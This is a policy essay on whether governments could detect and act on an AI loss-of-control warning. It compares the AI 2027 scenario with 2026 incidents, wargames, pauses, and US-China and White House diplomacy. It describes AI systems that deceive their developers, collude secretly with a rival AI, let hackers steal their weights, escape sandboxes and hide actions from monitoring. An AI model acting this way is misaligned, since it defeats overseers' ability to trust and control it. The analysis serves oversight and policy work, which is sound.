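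An employee who wanted to warn the government directly might not know how. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the US government could detect a loss of control over AI. It imagines a company whose newest system makes its research ten times as fast. Some employees think the company is about to endanger national security, but they don't know whom to contact or what would make officials take them seriously. National security officials in this scenario have heard of the danger but give it less attention than China or the misuse of AI by criminals.

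The evidence in that scenario is also ambiguous. The system sometimes tries to deceive people or hack its data centre, but with no apparent motive, and it usually behaves like a helpful assistant. Evaluators believe they could not tell if it were lying.

Wasil and colleagues recommend that a government agency regularly interview employees of the leading AI companies, run a hotline staffed by specialists who can recognise an AI emergency, and place auditors inside the companies, much like the resident inspectors that the government posts at nuclear plants. An inspector in OpenBrain's offices might have read the memo in September, when the company could still have investigated without a political crisis. But the inspector could have reported only the alignment team's findings, which were inconclusive.

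In July 2026, the first public warning of a serious incident came from the victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Officials could therefore have read about the attack four days before OpenAI made that connection. METR later investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files even though OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another.

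OpenAI also learned in August of a breach of an online portal for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, and reported it on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. Although the portal belonged to a government programme, officials who had not noticed the breach themselves would have had to wait for OpenAI to tell them.

A delay of that length may be tolerable when each AI system is only a little better than the last. But Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a delay of 10 to 40 days would cover about one and a half to six years of progress. By the time officials read the report, OpenBrain might already have replaced the system it described.

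Both real incidents were also easier to believe than the case against Agent-4. A break-in has a victim and usually leaves records that outsiders can examine. Agent-4 had not broken into anything when the researchers wrote their memo, so they were asking people to act on what it might be planning. The events of 2026 are encouraging evidence that governments will hear about an AI system that attacks someone, but much weaker evidence that they will hear about one that has not yet attacked.

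### Who can check the company's account

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helps assess Agent-4 in the 2026 scenario, is a real unit of the Commerce Department. It is small and has had a difficult year.

In April 2026 the White House asked the new director of the US government's AI-testing centre, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of starting. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models and sharing its work with other agencies. But the section on AI threats in a White House national security memo named security officials and didn't mention the centre.

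The administration later renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI.

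Two former government officials told the Associated Press that, by 8 November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*). The person who succeeded the April director had resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute was filling in. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

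Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Either could be true. A tester who reports to the White House has a shorter route to the president than one inside the Commerce Department, but if the president's advisers dislike a warning, Congress and the public may never see it. When the centre published its assessments, an outside scientist could at least point out that officials were ignoring one.

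The administration's testing framework has similar weaknesses. In June, President Trump ordered officials to finish it by 1 August, and they did. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details on the day the White House was due to brief them. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had not published the framework. It is voluntary and covers tests before deployment. OpenBrain could have complied with such a scheme while using Agent-4 internally, just as it kept its promise to the British government. A company that joined might also show officials its finished model but not the alignment team's memo.

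Private evaluators can give officials only part of the information they lack. The leading companies have promoted these evaluators as a check on their safety practices, but a company can limit what evaluators see or stop using them. Officials then have to rely on the company under suspicion or on employees willing to risk their careers.

European officials faced this problem in exercises that RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, to carry out cyberattacks on a huge scale. The players had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks themselves and depended on what its developer chose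 to tell them.

The government in the exercise had also publicly funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company would have meant admitting that officials had backed the wrong project. The American government in *AI 2027* puts itself in a similar position when it announces that it has brought OpenBrain under control. Although the exercise concerned criminal misuse, where the harm was already visible, players still spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. A memo about a system's hidden goals would give them even less evidence to judge by.

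### What officials did in wargames

In spring 2025, RAND also began running Robot Insurgency, a game about an AI system that escapes human control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions, with 11 to 14 players each and 50 in total. Seven players were current or former senior officials at the level of the roles in the game, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts. Only the last session consisted entirely of people with government experience.

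Each session lasted two hours. Players played cabinet-level officials on a committee of the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second round, set a week later, players received confirmation that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread around the world, and were taking over factories.

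In every session, players argued in the first round about who was responsible for the attack. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down computer networks. The players could not prepare to fight China while asking for its help, so they wanted better ways to trace an attack.

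They did think some measures were worth taking whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. All four groups also wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but doubted that the government could do it without help from the companies that made and ran them. Smith and colleagues don't give vote counts, so it is unclear how many players favoured each response.

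The players knew that something terrible had happened and had to find out who had done it, whereas the Oversight Committee knows which system is under suspicion and has to decide whether it has done anything wrong. The players were eventually told as an established fact that the AI was responsible, so they never had to decide whether to believe a worried researcher. The game is therefore better evidence of what officials would do in a confirmed emergency than of whether they would recognise one in time.

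Four sessions are also too few to show how often officials would make a particular choice. All four groups wanted shutdowns, but even if only 47 per cent of such groups would want them, four out of four would do so about 5 per cent of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The organisers also changed the scenario slightly between sessions. By Girven's count, RAND has run 52 sessions across nine AI crisis scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, but that averages fewer than six sessions per scenario.

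Smith and colleagues use games to find out which questions matter in a poorly understood problem, and what information and abilities players wish they had. RAND does not claim that the games measure how often officials would choose a given option. One useful finding is that players could not choose a response until they knew who was responsible. This came up in every session and has an obvious explanation, so it probably does not depend much on who was playing.

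The AI Futures Project's exercises come closer to the branch point because they include companies, safety researchers and a player who controls the AI. One participant has described two of them. In the first, the American president was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected a real president to be. The president led an international pause and the humans won easily. But the organisers had given the president that concern before the game started, so the victory shows how useful a convinced official would be but not how anyone would become convinced.

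In the second exercise, China's leaders were the worried and competent ones, and the other players acted as they thought their real counterparts would. The AI player drew its goals from a set that included both aligned and misaligned ones, and the AIs won easily. American companies tested their system but didn't detect that it was power-seeking, because they mostly tested for flagrant misbehaviour, which it would have avoided. The participant also concluded that once AI systems are capable enough, everyone important needs an AI adviser. A misaligned system can then influence the people who are supposed to judge it, even early in a game.

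The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has run an exercise with a set-up more like the leaked memo. *Responding to the Unknown* describes the exercise, which began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab and later added signs of foreign interference. A more direct test would give some groups only the alarms from probes and others the contradictory lies, and compare how many groups of each kind voted to stop.

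Even that would probably overestimate how readily officials would believe such a warning. People who agree to play a game about advanced AI expect the AI to cause trouble, but a real official would hear the warning on an ordinary working day. *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), an online supplement to the book about Sable, says that policymakers in Washington often assume the companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry expect regulation to solve the problem. It also quotes an AI policy adviser's impression, from June 2025, that most of Congress did not believe the companies were really trying to build superintelligence.

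That impression is now dated, since the White House uses the word in the name of its AI task force. But an official can believe that superintelligence is coming and want America to have it first without believing that a particular American system is deceiving its developers.

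## Would fear of losing to China decide the matter?

An official can believe that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and still vote to keep using it. The argument for this has four premises: the leading Chinese company is close behind, it will continue if the American company pauses, a small lead is enough to decide the contest, and a Chinese victory would be as bad as an AI takeover. If all four were true, a pause would replace a possible disaster with an almost certain one.

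People make this argument outside fiction too. According to *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026), even some supporters of a slowdown accept the argument that the United States would have to race because it could not make sure that China had slowed down as well. Choussat and Khoja, who work at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, think the argument is wrong.

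### How far behind is China?

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and stealing Agent-2 helps it cut the gap to two months by August 2027. By then DeepCent has lost its last spy and faces tighter export controls, so the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink. If OpenBrain had guarded Agent-2 better in February, it could probably have paused for longer in October without losing its lead.

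The real gap between American and Chinese AI is hard to measure because companies choose when to release their models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released o1, a model of similar ability. *AI 2027* puts the true gap at more than a month, since OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for a long time before releasing it.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. This is a rough figure from 2025, and a short gap helps MIRI's argument that a pause by one country would not be enough. But even a six-month lead would make a large difference to the Oversight Committee. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain needs about three months to replace Agent-4 with an equally capable and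 safer system. With a two-month lead, it would fall behind its rival before finishing that work, but with a six-month lead it would still be ahead.

Racing may not preserve the lead either. Choussat and Khoja point out that employees move between AI companies and discuss breakthroughs on Slack, that foreign governments can bribe or coerce insiders, and that hackers have many ways in. They expect a country that raced at full speed to leak enough secrets for its rival to catch up in algorithms. If they are right, a pause would sacrifice less of the United States' lead than it seems to, because some of that lead would have disappeared anyway. Kokotajlo's more recent view, that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress and would slow along with it, supports the same conclusion.

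### Would a few months settle the contest?

At Agent-4's speed, a two-month lead equals more than eight years of ordinary progress, but the advantage would shrink once research reached its limits. An appendix to *AI 2027* describes a hypothetical case in which human researchers would reach diminishing returns and physical limits after another five to ten years. AI systems progressing 100 times as fast would reach the same limits in about 18 to 37 days. A rival a few weeks behind would then reach them too, so the leader would have to act decisively before then.

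In AI 2027, the president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent after the theft of Agent-2, but they do little immediate damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent draws level with OpenBrain for about two months, but this does not decide the outcome.

A decisive lead would also give the losing country a reason to attack before it was too late. In August, Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80 per cent of America's AI chips. Later, in the slowdown ending, Chinese leaders consider going to war if they cannot get a joint slowdown. An official who thinks a few months' lead would be decisive should therefore expect racing to raise the risk of war.

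### Is a Chinese victory as bad as a takeover?

In the race ending, AI kills almost everyone. Under Chinese domination, people would still be alive and might one day change how they were governed. An official could reply that they never would, because a government with superintelligence could detect and defeat all opposition. This is a serious worry, but the official would have to think such a regime both likely and permanent before treating the two outcomes as equally bad.

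Chinese leaders also fear losing to the United States, and in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* their government falls. A Chinese official who foresaw this would have a strong reason to keep racing. To get China to stop, the United States would probably have to offer some assurance that the Chinese government would survive.

### A rule for weighing the two dangers

A simple rule, invented here as an illustration and used in none of the scenarios, shows how the premises fit together. Let p be the chance that the AI is misaligned, r the share of the takeover risk that a slowdown would remove, and T the loss from a takeover. Let q be the chance of a Chinese victory that the slowdown would add, and C the loss if China won. Officials should slow down if

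p × r × T > q × C.

Suppose that p is 0.3, r is 0.5 and q is 0.4. Slowing down then avoids an average loss of 0.15 T and adds one of 0.4 C, so it is worthwhile only if C is below 0.375 T, meaning that a Chinese victory would be less than three-eighths as bad as a takeover. A treaty that cut q to 0.1 would raise the limit to 1.5 T, so slowing down would be worthwhile even to an official who thought a Chinese victory somewhat worse than a takeover.

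The table keeps r at 0.5 and varies the official's suspicion of Agent-4. It includes the doubtful official's 8 per cent and the more suspicious colleague's 53 per cent, both from before they heard about Agent-4's lies, and the 97 per cent the colleague reached afterwards.

| Chance that Agent-4 is misaligned | Slow down alone (q = 0.4) if C is below | Slow down under a treaty (q = 0.1) if C is below |
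|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.10 T | 0.40 T |
| 30% | 0.375 T | 1.5 T |
| 53% | 0.66 T | 2.65 T |
| 97% | 1.21 T | 4.85 T |

If an official considers the two losses equal, T and C cancel out and the rule becomes p × r > q. With r at 0.5, the official should slow down alone only if the chance of misalignment is above 80 per cent, but should accept the treaty if it is above 20 per cent. A treaty can therefore do as much to justify a slowdown as a great deal of new evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned.

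The rule's most important omission is that China's AI may be misaligned too, so a Chinese victory could turn into an AI takeover. If the chance of this is s, the average loss from a Chinese victory is (1 − s) × C + s × T. Suppose C is 0.3 T, which is low enough to justify slowing down alone in the first example. If s is 0.5, the average loss rises to 0.65 T, which is above the limit of 0.375 T for slowing down alone but well below the limit of 1.5 T under the treaty. The possibility that DeepCent's system is also misaligned therefore weakens the case for slowing down alone and makes it more important to slow down jointly.

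Strong evidence against Agent-4 should also make American officials more suspicious of the Chinese system, because DeepCent works from a stolen copy of Agent-2, an ancestor of Agent-4, and has fewer alignment experts than OpenBrain.

The rule also leaves out the risk of war and treats the decision as final. A short pause can show officials whether a longer one is necessary, as when the lock on Agent-4's shared memory exposes its lies. Because q depends on the pause's length, a committee might sensibly agree to a one-month pause but refuse a year-long one.

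### How China behaves in the three stories

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China wants to stop and offers concessions, but the American government is the obstacle to a joint pause.

In the slowdown ending, both governments are to blame for the lack of a deal. By December 2027 China has caught up, but it fears that OpenBrain's extra computing power will soon put America too far ahead to catch. Diplomats discuss halting AI development, merging the two countries' research into one international project, and creating an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes. But the governments do nothing, because neither wants to look as though it is giving in and neither trusts the available technology to catch the other cheating.

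Meanwhile, the Chinese company DeepCent has learned about Agent-4 and suspects that its own system has the same problem. It can't see how to slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick alignment method that seems to work but doesn't. OpenBrain makes the same mistake in the same position in the race ending.

At a summit in June 2028, American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2, China's newest system, is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if they can examine its weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick but agree to run tests designed by Safer-4, OpenBrain's superintelligent system, in their own data centres. DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that it sabotaged the tests and ask how long it has been in charge of security, and the talks make no further progress.

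In July, DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it cares nothing for China and offers a deal. The two systems design a public peace treaty and a private agreement to divide up space. The Chinese government signs only the public treaty, on DeepCent-2's advice. In its short summary of the ending, AI Futures Project describes the bargain as one between the United States and China's AI.

In the 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project, China's AI project is compromised much earlier. Agent-4, which handles OpenBrain's security, expects its makers to catch it and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent has its own system, Deep-1, study the copy. Deep-1 is also misaligned, and by then it runs most of DeepCent's research. The two systems secretly work together, and China takes the lead in November with an AI that the Chinese government does not control.

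The White House had begun to consider a joint pause in October, when it shut down Agent-4, and was funding better ways to verify one. But by this time China's leaders were getting their advice about Agent-4 from Agent-4's ally, and there was no treaty until December.

Of these three versions of China, the one in the failed talks of December 2027 is the most plausible because it needs the fewest special assumptions. Rival governments often distrust each other's promises. China's eagerness in the race ending has an understandable motive, since a country losing a race benefits if everyone stops. But its leader also has to believe his own safety researchers, and *AI 2027* does not describe his "unprecedented concessions", so readers cannot judge whether a real president would have accepted them.

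The 2026 scenario requires more to go wrong than the others. The American system has to help the thieves, the Chinese system has to be misaligned and willing to cooperate, and the staff of both companies have to miss all of it. Kokotajlo admitted that he had not thought carefully about such an alliance before reading the scenario. It is easier to believe that China could steal and run a misaligned system that endangers both countries even without an ally.

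None of the three stories shows China refusing a US offer of a joint pause that both sides could check and that came early enough to matter, so they give little support to the premise that China would carry on regardless. They suggest that China becomes more interested in a deal as it falls behind, which is also when an American president is most tempted to keep going.

### What the two governments have agreed to discuss

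The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that Beijing seemed to treat the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much like earlier talks on climate.

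If China wanted access to chips in 2024, it would probably want the same in return for a pause. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Washington should reject any exchange of chips for safety commitments and calls a grand bargain "neither realistic nor desirable". American negotiators who took this advice would have to offer China something else.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in China in May 2026, ending a two-year freeze, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Both governments worry about misuse by terrorists and criminals, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Misuse is an easier subject than misalignment because neither government has to admit that one of its own companies may have lost control of its best system.

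Officials then discussed AI in September during trade consultations. A report from the state news agency Xinhua, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), calls the exchanges candid and constructive. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

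On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Presidents Trump and Xi would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November. In his speech, which appears in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he mentioned sharing ways to test advanced models before release and ways to keep human judgement in command. The two presidents expect to meet again in December.

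None of this limits what either country's companies may build or use internally. The talks have not yet lowered q in the decision rule by much, but they give officials a place to begin negotiating if a crisis comes.

The incident channel would be most useful after an attack by a rogue AI, when each government might blame the other. In RAND's wargame, players could not choose a response until they knew who was responsible, and a credible message from Beijing might have helped them. The channel would be harder to use for a warning like the memo about Agent-4, because an American official who shared such a warning would be telling China that the United States might have to switch off its best system.

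Recent public statements don't suggest that Beijing is the more reluctant government. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's position. But Xi risks little by making such statements, and China would gain from any rule that slowed the country leading in AI. A better test would be whether China let foreign inspectors into its AI companies.

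### Could each country check that the other had stopped?

According to Choussat and Khoja, sceptics argue that neither country would accept inspections that exposed its trade secrets. Devices that could monitor AI chips without revealing secrets cannot yet reliably withstand a determined government, which might extract a chip's security keys or use lasers to alter its data. A joint slowdown would then have to wait for years of research.

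One proposal, "whole-lab inspection", would give up on protecting secrets and let American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question staff, examine hardware, and read internal messages, code and records of how the company used its computing power, but they could not change anything. Most AI companies already record much of what their employees do, so inspectors would mainly need permission to see those records. To stop AI systems from improving AI by themselves, inspectors could check what each computing job was for, starting with those that used the most computing power.

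Choussat and Khoja argue that companies would lose little by admitting inspectors, because foreign spies can already steal most of their secrets. Their argument is more convincing for 2026 than for the world of *AI 2027*. By December 2027 in the slowdown ending, both countries have protected their projects so well that neither can do the other much harm through hacking. Admitting inspectors then would mean giving up real secrecy.

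MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, relies more on controlling chips. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval above 10²². The upper limit would rule out new models that take as much computation to train as DeepSeek's R1, which is already fairly old and took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these would let people build stronger systems within the same limits. MIRI acknowledges that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead.

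Both plans have to deal with secret data centres. Choussat and Khoja would compare chipmakers' sales records with the chips each country declared, then check satellite images and electricity use for discrepancies. Few companies can make advanced chips, so a large hidden project would be hard to supply, but a smaller one could still matter. In the 2026 scenario, the treaty's enforcers hope to keep undeclared computing power below 5 per cent of the world's total. China has only 10 per cent in *AI 2027*, so a hidden project at that limit could have half as much computing power as the whole country.

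The same scenario, from the AI Futures Project, shows the drawbacks a treaty might have if governments made it before they had good monitoring technology. Inspectors cut the high-speed cables between the few AI chips still running, because that is the only sure way to stop anyone from training a model. Chips that can enforce the treaty by themselves take nearly a year to make in sufficient numbers.

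Choussat and Khoja compare their proposal to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's nuclear warheads. But warheads change slowly, and an inspector can recognise one. By September 2027 in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's own staff can barely follow what Agent-4 is doing, and a visiting inspector would probably understand less. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could use the company's AI agents to search its records, but at OpenBrain they would be relying on Agent-4, the AI under suspicion.

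Slow detection would also do more harm at that stage, since a company that cheated unnoticed for a month could gain about four years of progress. Human inspectors would therefore be much more useful before AI systems took over most of the research. In *AI 2027*, diplomats discuss a treaty in August, a month before Agent-4 appears, and that is probably the last time such inspections could have worked well.

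## Would officials want to intervene?

In *AI 2027* and the 2026 scenario built on it, a public warning soon leads the government to intervene in the company's decisions. It acts because voters are angry and because officials fear the system themselves and distrust a company that has become very powerful.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work for safety reasons. Despite considerable anger, fear and distrust, federal officials mostly left the decision to the companies.

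### What the companies stopped

OpenAI's first pause came in August. An unreleased model had escaped its closed environment, so the company paused some training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It also paused work on its next model, Astra, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. Anthropic paused some of its training that summer after hacks by rogue agents.

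OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called it the company's second pause in three months. This one covered internal use as well as training. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI's statement that it restarted reinforcement learning (training by reward) and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During those 11 days, OpenAI did something close to what the worried researchers in *AI 2027* ask the Oversight Committee to do.

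OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed. It announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

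### What they asked Washington for

OpenBrain's leaders accept the Oversight Committee because the White House leaves them little choice. In 2026, many people at real AI companies asked the government to get involved.

On 28 July, about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow down AI that automates AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they didn't want a pause but did want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,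 OpenAI, and Meta*).

Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet. Under his three-step plan, companies would first give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, then the leading companies would coordinate how fast they advance, and finally governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic promised to take the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day.

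The second step needs the government because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and rival companies that agree to slow product development can look like a cartel. Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated between the companies "or at least" enabled them to cooperate.

### "Go ahead"

President Trump responded on 13 September by calling the warnings exaggerated, blaming unnamed "negative forces", and saying "whoever wins AI, wins", according to KMUW's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that an emergency session to regulate AI would lose the race to China, and that he wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer. Five days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said, "We can't pause." His reason, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, was that the Chinese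 would not pause and that nothing else would matter if they pulled ahead.

Other officials told the companies to stop if they were worried. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said on Fox News on 20 September that a company that believed its technology was unsafe should stop building it and did not need anyone to force it to. According to a Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), he also thought the government had enough tools to deal with such problems and had used them before.

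David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, made the same argument at greater length. His post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow it down themselves. He added that they had selfish reasons to, since they would be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers prefer a predictable product. He told them to stop pretending that "antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel".

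Sacks was right that a company does not need permission to pause. OpenAI had already paused once and did so again a week later. But his advice is harder to follow for two companies than for one, because if either OpenAI or Anthropic slows down alone, the other can overtake it. Sacks seemed to recognise this, because he also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two of them "to agree not to build it". An agreement between the two leading competitors to hold back a product might need the antitrust relief he refused.

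On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the chief executives' public exchange on 12 September was part of an illegal agreement to slow down. The plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (The Korea Times, 2026). AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", or an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the headline of *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

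Officials in 2026 distrusted the AI companies as much as the officials in *AI 2027* distrust OpenBrain. In the story, this distrust gives officials a reason to take a share in the company's decisions, but it led Sacks to doubt the warning, which he suspected might be a bid for favourable regulation or an "election-season psyop". That suspicion is harder to hold in *AI 2027*, because the warning comes from a whistleblower and OpenBrain's leaders want to carry on. A warning is easier to dismiss when a chief executive publishes it along with a list of policies he would like.

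Washington also had little to lose from the pauses. In June, Sacks had estimated that America led China by six to nine months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. An 11-day pause at one company would use up about 6 per cent of a six-month lead, even if China did not slow down. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "If you can't control it, then don't do it," but he also said that China would race ahead if "we just pause all development". So "go ahead" is good evidence that officials will tolerate a short pause by one or two companies, but poor evidence that they would tolerate one long enough for the country to lose its lead, which is what the Oversight Committee has to consider.

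### The models that officials did stop

The same administration had already shown that it would restrict a company's models when it saw a reason to. On 12 June, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released only that week. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own employees, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers in response, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*.

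Two weeks later, the Commerce Department gave some trusted American organisations access to Mythos 5, and it lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said he didn't mind extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

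Officials did not need much evidence to intervene in June 2026, when the government stopped two models before examining them. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible narrow method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, and that other public models could also find the minor software flaws in the demonstration. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the people who want to stop Agent-4 have to prove their case.

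The difference probably lies in the kind of danger. Anthropic's best guess was that the government feared someone would misuse the model, and keeping a powerful tool away from hostile foreigners is a familiar task for national security officials. It also fits with wanting to beat China, unlike halting training because a model may have its own goals. The June order took products away from customers but did not require Anthropic to stop developing new ones, whereas OpenAI's pauses interrupted research.

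The scenarios are realistic in showing officials willing to intervene, but the reason they give for it may not be. If the memo about Agent-4 leaked to an administration like this one, the White House might step in more because of the claim that the system could help make biological weapons than because of the evidence of misalignment. It would then probably ask who could get access to Agent-4. OpenBrain could truthfully say that it was keeping the system inside the company, but that is where Agent-4 is most dangerous.

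### The accord of 29 September

The administration's main response to the September warnings was the 308-word White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September, nine days into OpenAI's second pause, with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised four layers of checks on its most advanced models. On 3 December, members of the president's AI task force met the companies and set dates, which appear in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

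| What each company promised in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor the abilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
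| An independent committee of its board of directors | "Aim to" have it meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. It contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. According to Kumari in *US AI accord*, there is also no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, so each company can choose who examines it. The text does acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves.

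Critics said this was too little. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, said the accord was no substitute for law and that the time between generations of models was now "measured in weeks". At that pace, several new models could appear in the four months between the signing and the last deadline. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, told the Associated Press that similar promises under President Biden had at least included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. Her comments appear in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*.

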